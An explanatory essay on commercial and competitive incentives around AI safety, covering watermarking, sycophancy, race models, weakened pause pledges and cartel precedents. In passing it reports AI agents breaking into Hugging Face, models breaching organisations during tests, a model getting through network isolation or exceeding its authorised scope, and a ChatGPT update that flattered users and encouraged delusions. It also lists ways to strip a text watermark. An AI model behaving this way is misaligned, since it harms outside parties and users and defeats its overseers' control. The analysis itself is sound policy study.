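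How much the delay harmed patients is also uncertain. Experts told the *Times* that the two drugs have roughly equal risks and benefits for most people, since TAF can cause weight gain and higher cholesterol. But the difference could matter a great deal for people with brittle bones or kidney disease.

### ChatGPT's unreleased watermark

OpenAI's text watermark is the clearest reported case of an AI developer holding back a safety measure partly because the measure might drive users away. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a detector recognise text written by a particular model. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, designed OpenAI's so that it doesn't noticeably change how the text reads.

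A language model gives each possible next word a probability and picks one at random. Aaronson's method makes the pick depend on a secret key. For each candidate word, a program uses the key and the last few words to produce a number *r* between 0 and 1. If the word's probability is *p*, its score is *r* to the power of 1/*p*, and the model writes the word with the highest score. For example, if "large" has a probability of 0.6 and an *r* of 0.5, its score is 0.31. If "big" has a probability of 0.4 and an *r* of 0.7, its score is 0.41, so the model writes "big". Over many sentences, the model still picks "large" 60% of the time.

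Anyone with the key can recompute *r* for each word and add up −ln(1 − *r*). The total averages 1 per word for ordinary text, and 1.5 per word for marked text if the model was always choosing between two equally likely words. A 200-word marked passage would therefore total about 300 instead of 200, and chance usually moves the ordinary total by only about 14. The method is weaker on short passages and where the model had little choice of words.

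In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's watermarking tool had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents, it detected 99.9% of passages with enough ChatGPT text. In one survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival didn't. In another, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one.

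OpenAI gave other reasons for caution. A user could remove the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then deleting it. The company also worried that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a language that isn't their own.

OpenAI had a working watermarking tool, and the survey gave it reason to expect lost business if it used the tool. The survey probably overstated the loss, because people often say they will leave a service and then stay. OpenAI's objections are reasonable but don't fully explain the decision, since an imperfect watermark would still detect text that people copy without changing it. OpenAI would also receive little of the benefit, because many of the people who would gain, such as teachers and readers of fake reviews, aren't the ones using ChatGPT to write.

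Google has added a watermark called SynthID to text from its Gemini chatbot. In October 2024 its researchers reported a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses in which users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. So watermarking was practical at scale, and at least one major competitor was doing it. Losing some chatbot users would also hurt Google less, because it earned most of its money elsewhere.

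Some laws now limit this choice. Since September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated content, including text. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated text detectable by machines as far as technically feasible. This requirement began to apply in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. A rule that binds every developer removes most of the concern raised by OpenAI's survey, because users can't easily switch to a rival without a watermark.

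### When users like the less safe version

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which made its responses much more flattering and agreeable. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

In its account of the problem, published in May, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Along with other changes, this weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI chose to release the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. It had no specific test for flattery, and trials with users had looked good.

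A *New York Times* investigation in November 2025 reported that people who tried the flattering version of ChatGPT were more likely to come back each day. Unlike cases where a product harms strangers, the users who might be harmed preferred the version that could harm them. In 2025 experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though it made them less inclined to repair the relationship.

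The April release looks more like a bad mistake than a plan to trade safety for usage, since OpenAI reversed it quickly and in public. Later events are better evidence of a continuing conflict between the two. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less, but after complaints it brought the older GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. According to the *Times*, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI said it judged ChatGPT by whether it helped people, not by how long they spent on it. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

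OpenAI's goal of winning more daily users gave staff a reason to prefer the more agreeable model. Daily use was easier to measure than the harm from flattery, which took longer to appear. But the goal doesn't show that OpenAI removed a safeguard to reach it.

### The pledge of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Safety research can lose out in the same way, because it needs chips that could otherwise be used to train or run products. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years.

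Leike resigned in May 2024, saying his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

The pledge's wording was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The pledge might have meant 20 units spread evenly over four years, which is five a year. If the company's supply then grew to 500 units a year, those five units would be only 1% of the total. But *Fortune*'s sources said the team hadn't received its share even on a modest reading of the pledge, and OpenAI closed the team before the four years were over.

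OpenAI continued alignment research in other teams, so the broken promise doesn't show how much safety work the company did overall. Records of how it divided its chips would show that. The incentive to favor products over safety research is still fairly clear. OpenAI keeps the revenue from a new product, while a general method for controlling very capable systems would also protect people who never pay OpenAI, and rivals could use the method if OpenAI published it.

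### When business customers pay for reliability

Some customers pay for safety, especially businesses that have to deal with a model's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. An airline in that position has good reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer errors like this.

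*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this kind of market mathematically. One provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add safety training with their own data before they compete for customers. They bear the cost of accidents, such as bad advice about a cancellation, while the provider isn't directly liable.

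An agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *N* is the amount of useful safety data, *b* measures how much accidents cost when there is little data, and β is how quickly more data reduces that cost. An agency that adds data lowers its costs and can take customers from its competitors. Each agency ignores its competitors' losses when deciding how much to spend, so the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

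When *m* agencies offer services that are interchangeable to a degree γ between 0 and 1, each agency's incentive to cut accident costs is (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ) times as strong as the industry's. With four agencies and a γ of 0.5, it is twice as strong. If β is also 1 and the agencies do all the training, they reach a safety level about 41% above the level that maximises industry profit.

That isn't necessarily too much safety. In the same example, the agencies do about 6% less than would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' gains, though they exceed that level too if γ is 0.8. Even this wider measure leaves out the harm that customers suffer in accidents.

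The provider can charge more for a safer model, so it has a reason to invest in safety even though nobody can sue it. But it gets only part of the benefit through bargaining. Suppose it gets half, charges a flat subscription, and has to quadruple its data to double its usefulness to the agencies. If the agencies also do some training, the provider does only a quarter as much training as would be best for the industry.

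In this case the agencies make up the difference, so the final product is just as safe. But this is wasteful, because each agency pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. Tsoy says only that the provider *may* underinvest, because competition among the agencies can increase its investment when they leave all the training to it. A legal minimum raises safety in the model, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

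Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training. Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes a product less useful. That is reasonable when correcting an airline chatbot that gives wrong information, but OpenAI expected a watermark to drive users away, and many people preferred the flattering version of ChatGPT.

Developers do add some safeguards that mainly protect people other than their customers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These safeguards reduce use relatively little, since hardly any customers need that kind of help. Even when customers won't pay for a safeguard, developers can have other reasons to add it, such as fear of regulation, fear of a ruined reputation,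 or their own concern about the danger. They would have more reason to leave out a safeguard that made a model noticeably worse at coding, because they would lose business they depend on. Most such precautions were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few governments had begun to require some of them.

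## Competition that speeds capabilities and squeezes safety

Safety work takes time, and a developer that takes that time may lose its lead to one that doesn't. On this view, the main distortion in AI development is haste, because competition brings capabilities sooner than they would otherwise arrive and leaves less time for safety work.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this argument. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. In one case, there are two teams, µ is 1, and each team thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level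 of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. More information raises the risk. If the two teams know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk is about 67%, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, cuts safety further.

### A race in which firms can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once and can't react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can set their development speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

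There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The risk of disaster at any moment can rise as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Their profits grow at α − β if both race, and at *g*(α − β) if both pace (move exactly as fast as the safety threshold).

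Suppose the firms are tied at the threshold, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever either firm is above it. A profit that starts at 1 and grows forever at rate *x* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) today, where *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits. The two options are therefore worth:

- **Pacing forever:** 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), since there is no risk.
- **Racing forever:** 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). The hazard adds to the discount rate because a firm may not survive to collect later profits.

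Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the first denominator is no bigger than the second. The discount rate cancels out, leaving λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). In other words, the firms prefer pacing if the hazard is at least as large as the growth they would give up. (When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

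Suppose α − β is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.25, all measured per year. The cutoff is then a hazard of 0.1. Pacing is worth 6.7 times current annual profit at any hazard. Racing is worth 9.1 times current annual profit at a hazard of 0.06, so both firms prefer to race, but only 5.0 times at a hazard of 0.15, so both prefer to pace.

Two firms that care only about profit would therefore both choose to race even at a hazard of 0.06, which means a 45% chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to others.

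### Why racing can continue when both firms prefer pacing

At a hazard of 0.15, both firms are better off pacing, but each may still race. Let α be 0.4 and β be 0.2, and suppose for a moment that each firm picks one speed and keeps it forever. The values to the first firm are:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| **Firm races** | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that slows down alone does especially badly because it falls behind and its rival's model creates the same danger anyway.

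Pacing becomes possible once firms can see and respond to each other's moves. If one starts racing and the other immediately follows, the first gets 5.0 instead of 10.0, which is less than the 6.7 it had from pacing. But racing is still an equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival to race no matter what gets 2.5 by pacing and 5.0 by racing, so it races, and the rival reasons the same way.

A firm that is ahead and at the threshold can keep the danger at zero by pacing until its rival catches up. It gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth by doing so, or 0.2 in the example. If the hazard is above 0.2, the leader would slow down even against a rival that always raced, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.1 and 0.2, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, so expecting a race can still lead to one.

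Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people who want their country to win an AI race usually assume the other side will race regardless. This assumption exaggerates the case for speed, because one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race.

Pausing also becomes less attractive as the firms get further above the threshold. During a pause, their profits stop growing, and the models they have already built remain dangerous until safety catches up. In the example, both firms would rather keep racing if safety needed more than about 15 months to catch up. They would reach that point after about 15 months of racing together, so a firm that wants to coordinate risks losing the chance if it delays.

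### Hidden models and uncertain rivals

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can't respond to a rival's progress until it sees it. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose internal models become visible only when deployed, after a fixed lag. A firm can race in secret during that lag, and it keeps the resulting lead even if its rival starts racing once it finds out.

With a hazard of 0.15, racing would be so bad for both firms in the example that they could sustain pacing with a lag of up to about four years. The longest tolerable lag falls to about eight months with a hazard of 0.11, just above the cutoff. A gap of several months between internal and public models could therefore do no harm to pacing or make it impossible, depending on how dangerous the firms believe racing is.

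This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases risk, but their teams can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to reward restraint. Real developers can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide, though news that a rival is close behind could still make a developer hurry.

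Transparency has another drawback if stopping is permanent, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026). If each firm learns of the other's stop only after a delay, it may prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. Faster detection shortens this wait and so makes waiting more attractive. A moderate improvement in transparency can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, although fast enough detection restores it.

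The same paper considers firms that suspect their rival is a type that never stops. If each firm thinks this likely enough, both race until disaster strikes, even if neither is that type. Trust matters less when a pause is reversible, because a firm that stops can start again if it was wrong about its rival.

### Doubts about the assumptions

The hardest assumption to apply is that safety and capability lie on the same scale, so everyone can see when one has passed the other. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that neither capability nor control has an agreed single measure. A model might be well protected against misuse by novices but not against its own tendency to exceed its instructions. Two firms could sincerely disagree about whether they had passed the threshold, and each could see the other's continued work as cheating.

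Firms may also disagree about the hazard. If one firm believes it is 0.15 and the other believes it is 0.06, the second prefers racing to any amount of pacing, so the first can't deter it by threatening to race. The model also leaves out the direct cost of development. Large training bills give a firm some reason to go slower, but once it has signed contracts to buy computing power, those contracts give it some reason to go faster.

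The model of hidden development has a different weakness, which is that it counts a new AI system as dangerous only once the firm deploys it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a secret race can put people at risk before any rival or regulator knows about it.

Finally, in these models a disaster hurts every firm equally, but many real accidents mainly hurt the developer responsible and its immediate victims. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model, the risk falls only on developers that skip safety, so a firm has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

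Developers may still choose unsafe development when they bear some of the risk themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all led people to choose unsafe development, so their attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their choices. People playing a game are a rough substitute for a company with a board and lawyers, but the result suggests that competition can encourage unsafe development even when it puts the developer at risk.

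### Weaker pledges

Anthropic's own explanation for dropping a safety pledge is the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes wording from the company's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which implied that Anthropic would pause training if its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

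Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is close to the reasoning of the firm that gets 2.5 by slowing down alone. Anthropic still promised to delay a highly capable model if it had a significant lead and couldn't make a strong case that the risk was contained, but only while it believed it had that lead. It made a similar promise for when all competitors with such models had strong safety measures. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while careless ones moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

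In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The last is a good reason to rewrite a promise even for a company without rivals.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic kept its existing protections. The second version of the policy had already allowed the company to lower its standards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because Anthropic would now publish regular reports on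 the overall risk from its models. They still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity conceded that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself. That is a fair criticism of a safety promise that the company could withdraw. But Anthropic announced its six-week training delay nine months after removing the pledge, so the change clearly didn't end unilateral restraint.

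Other developers have made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited conditions that depend on competitors, according to the institute's summary page. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

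The index gave no company more than a C− for existential safety, which covers preparation for dangers that could end or permanently cripple humanity. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies, mostly on information the companies had made public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on such dangers and that several reviewers share its concerns. This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old policies with new ones.

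A change to a pledge is also only indirect evidence of what a company does, because the company may never have intended to keep the original promise, or may continue the practice after dropping the promise. The conditions about competitors are more informative because they show that developers expect rivals' behaviour to affect how safe they can be.

### Shorter tests

Reports about testing come closer to showing what companies do. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a planned launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

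In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside testers now had days to examine new models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months to examine that model and found some dangers only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

Automation probably explains some of the shorter testing times in 2025, since software can run thousands of standard tests overnight. But it helps less with finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and commercial pressure could also have shortened the testing. The one-week test of GPT-4o is better evidence of haste because the launch date directly explains why it was so short.

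One company's refusal to do a job may achieve little if another company does it. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of them. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said the deal left broad room for military use. Anthropic also benefited from refusing, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so competition for customers can reward restraint, at least when the public notices it.

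### The pauses of 2026

If haste explained everything, developers wouldn't stop work while their rivals carried on. But in the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did this several times:

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training, including some for Astra | Two weeks, and longer for the largest runs | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
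| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, as it said on 31 August | Its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model got through its network isolation |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It shelved the release | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

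(A training environment is a simulated task in which a model practises. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the shelved release on 28 September.)

In its first pause, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, not only the model involved in the break-in. It then checked each project before allowing it to resume. OpenAI said the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forkast reported that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety and alignment, said in August, "We are very far from everything running back to normal". In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had restarted its large reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on 28 August, once the run met new security requirements.

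These delays hurt OpenAI but were fairly short. Its two general pauses lasted about 25 days in total. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so shelving GPT-6.1 probably set OpenAI back by weeks rather than a generation. But a few weeks can matter a lot when rivals are only months apart, and OpenAI couldn't be sure beforehand that the delay would be short.

### Incidents, liability or caution

Incidents and alarming test results best explain when these developers stopped, since one preceded each of the four cases. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* describes how Astra's early cyber tests also contributed to OpenAI's August restrictions. This timing fits the race model in one respect, because an accident can raise a firm's estimate of the hazard from 0.06 to 0.15. But a firm that cared only about the shared hazard would gain little by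 stopping alone when it has a close rival.

A break-in also creates risks for the developer. It may have to compensate the victim, and its customers may worry about running its agents on their own computers. If it keeps the same isolation and another break-in follows, it can hardly call the second one unforeseeable. Another incident could also have hurt both companies' planned share sales, even without a lawsuit. These risks would lead a developer to pause the work that could cause another break-in until the isolation was better, which is roughly what OpenAI did in July and August.

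A careful developer with no fear of being sued might have done the same thing, so we can't tell from the scope of the pause whether liability or caution mattered more. It would help to have internal messages about who asked for the pause and why, and evidence of whether the company held back work that worried its safety staff but posed little legal risk.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also has a commercial explanation. An agent that exceeds its authority is a worse product, because it could delete a customer's files or send a message it shouldn't. OpenAI might have shelved the model even if it endangered nobody outside the customer's business.

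The best evidence for caution is Anthropic's six-week delay, which the company says didn't follow a particular incident. Reputation may also have mattered, because Anthropic would have looked insincere if it had called for an industry-wide slowdown and done nothing itself. Still, the delay is hard to explain by liability alone.

So private risk probably accounts for much of the restraint in 2026, and caution for an uncertain amount. If so, developers will be more willing to stop after accidents they would be blamed for than in response to a gradual rise in danger they all share. The race models are mostly about this shared danger, and the pauses are only weak evidence that competition would allow developers to deal with it.

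### Whether racing slows safety work

The claim that competition squeezes safety can mean that safety research makes less progress each year, or that it falls further behind capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues for the first, on the grounds that a race would take time and resources away from safety research. OpenAI's superalignment team, for example, reportedly went short of chips. The paper adds that a race would encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

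Advances in capabilities can also help safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe two ways this could happen. Researchers learn more about controlling powerful systems when they can study them, and capable models can do some of the safety research themselves. If so, slowing capabilities would also slow safety research. Racing may also bring in revenue that pays for larger safety teams.

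Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves this out because its safety threshold moves at the same speed whatever the firms do. Suppose instead that safety advances by 0.3 units a year plus 0.4 times the speed at which the leading developer advances capabilities. If the developer races at 1 unit a year, safety advances at 0.7. If it goes at 0.5, safety also advances at 0.5. Racing makes safety research 40% faster, but safety falls another 0.3 units behind capabilities every year. By the time capabilities had advanced 10 units, safety would have advanced 7 with racing and 10 at the slower speed. The danger from a model of a given capability depends more on how far safety has advanced relative to capabilities than on how fast safety research moves.

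Better models help much less with some safety work because it depends on slow experiments or on people outside the company. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models made biological weapons easier to build. It said that by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Researchers still learn from the trial, but they learn less about the models in use by then. Legislatures and hospitals also can't speed up to match each new release.

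Competition can also produce more safety work. Anthropic says its original policy led it to develop better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies had adopted such policies by early 2026. The filters are real safety progress, and a developer that wants a reputation for safety has a reason to build them, though some of the policies may have been mostly paperwork.

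The evidence that racing leaves safety further behind capabilities is stronger than the evidence that it reduces safety progress overall. Racing probably slows some safety work, especially long tests before a release and research that needs chips but doesn't improve a product. To know whether total safety progress falls, outsiders would need to see how developers divided their staff and computing power before and after competition intensified.

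## Agreements among rivals to slow down

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that keep going. If all the leading developers slow down together, customers have no better product to switch to, and each company saves some of the money it would have spent keeping up. Developers could therefore agree to slow down for profit as well as out of fear of a disaster.

### How an agreement not to innovate pays

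Suppose two firms each earn $50 million a year from similar products. An upgrade would cost a firm $20 million, and a firm that upgrades alone would take $30 million of business from the other. If both upgrade, they keep the customers they had. The first firm's earnings, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Rival keeps old product | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps old product** | 50 | 20 |
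| **Firm upgrades** | 60 | 30 |

Each firm does better by upgrading, whatever its rival does, so both upgrade and earn 30. If they could agree not to upgrade, each would earn 50, but their customers would go without an upgrade that they would have received at no extra charge under competition.

Firms no longer profit from the agreement if the upgrade attracts enough new spending. If it brought each firm another 25, both would earn 55 after upgrading and have no reason to hold back. Demand for AI has grown quickly enough that developers may well be in this position.

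High training costs make firms more willing to slow down. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, development is free, so firms gain from pacing only by avoiding a disaster. Suppose instead that racing costs a fixed share of a firm's profit, and that pacing at half the speed costs half as much. With the same growth and discount rates as in the earlier example and no risk of disaster, both firms prefer pacing only if racing uses up more than 80% of their profit. With a hazard of 0.06 a year, at which they preferred to race when development was free, the cutoff falls to about 42%. Two companies that are somewhat worried about a disaster might therefore agree to slow down only because it also saves money. Outsiders would struggle to tell how much each reason mattered.

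Firms that agree not to innovate also have to stop each other from cheating. This is harder than policing a price agreement, because anyone can see a price, while a research project can stay hidden until the product is ready. American car makers allegedly found two ways around this problem.

### The car makers' agreement on smog

By the early 1950s scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. Drivers had little reason to pay extra for a cleaner car, since one car makes almost no difference to the air its owner breathes. The main commercial risk for a car maker was that a rival would prove a pollution-control device worked and the government would then require all car makers to fit it.

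In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. Under a 1955 agreement, the companies shared their patents on these devices royalty-free, so a company that invented a better device gained little over its rivals. The Department said they had also agreed to introduce devices only on a common date, so no company could gain an advantage by introducing one first.

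The lawsuit described two delays. One involved a device that sends fumes from the engine's crankcase back to be burned. According to the Department, the companies could have fitted it nationwide on 1962 models but agreed to wait until 1963. The other involved exhaust controls in California, where state law would make such controls compulsory once officials had approved at least two devices. In early 1964 the car makers told the state that they couldn't have theirs ready before the 1967 models. That June, California approved four devices from outside manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers then fitted their own a year earlier than they had said was possible.

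That reversal is good evidence that the work was feasible, but weaker evidence of an agreement, because each of the four companies could have exaggerated the difficulty without consulting the others. A federal grand jury had spent about 18 months examining evidence of the alleged conspiracy, but the Department brought a civil case instead of criminal charges and settled it in September 1969. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine, but they had to end the patent arrangement, stop agreeing on when to install devices, and license the shared patents royalty-free to anyone who asked.

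Car-safety campaigner Ralph Nader and officials in Los Angeles objected that a settlement would keep the evidence from the public. Some of that evidence became public in 1971, when a congressman published a confidential Justice Department memorandum. The companies said that sharing research had helped them tackle smog faster. Cities and states later sued them over the alleged delay, with little success.

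### The German diesel case

The European Commission had much stronger evidence in its case against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. Their diesel cars sprayed a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

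Between June 2009 and October 2014, the companies held regular technical meetings at which they agreed on the sizes of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue their cars would use on average. Each company therefore knew that the others didn't plan to clean exhaust much better than the law required, though all of them had the technology to do so. As a result, none had to worry that a competitor would advertise a cleaner car.

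Daimler revealed the cartel to the Commission in return for immunity. The Commission inspected the companies' offices in 2017. Volkswagen later cooperated too, and all three companies admitted taking part. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million. The Commission gave Volkswagen and BMW a 20% discount because it had never punished a cartel only for restricting technical development.

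European law explicitly forbids competitors from agreeing to limit technical development, so the Commission didn't have to measure how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been. It found no evidence that the companies had coordinated on the illegal software Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests. BMW denied that the meetings had influenced its products.

The Commission objected to only some of the companies' cooperation. For example, it accepted that they could standardise the opening through which drivers refill AdBlue, because a standard opening makes cars more convenient without stopping any company from building cleaner cars.

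Both car cases concerned slowing a safety technology that mostly benefited people other than the buyer. An agreement to pace AI would slow capabilities, which customers want but which may be dangerous. It could therefore benefit the public, unlike an agreement that kept cars dirtier. It would also be harder to keep, because a developer that secretly trained a better model could win customers with it, while a car maker with cleaner exhaust might win very few.

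AI companies could still repeat the German car makers' mistake if they agreed on a safety standard and discouraged each other from exceeding it. A joint rule that every developer must run certain tests sets only a minimum, but a joint understanding that nobody will run more sets a maximum, as the agreement on AdBlue tanks did.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. The legal scholar Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent such a pause.

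On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*; Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

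The signatories said competitive pressure made it hard to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman, too, had discussed the "need" to slow development. By then the US government had already delayed both leading companies. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to split its release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers.

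Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps: letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies, having the companies coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and then seeking international agreement. He wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least allow them, which he thought would require "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

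Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day, but Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of them said which model would arrive later as a result.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

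Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that subscribers get less for the same price if the main rivals agree to improve their models more slowly than competition would force them to.

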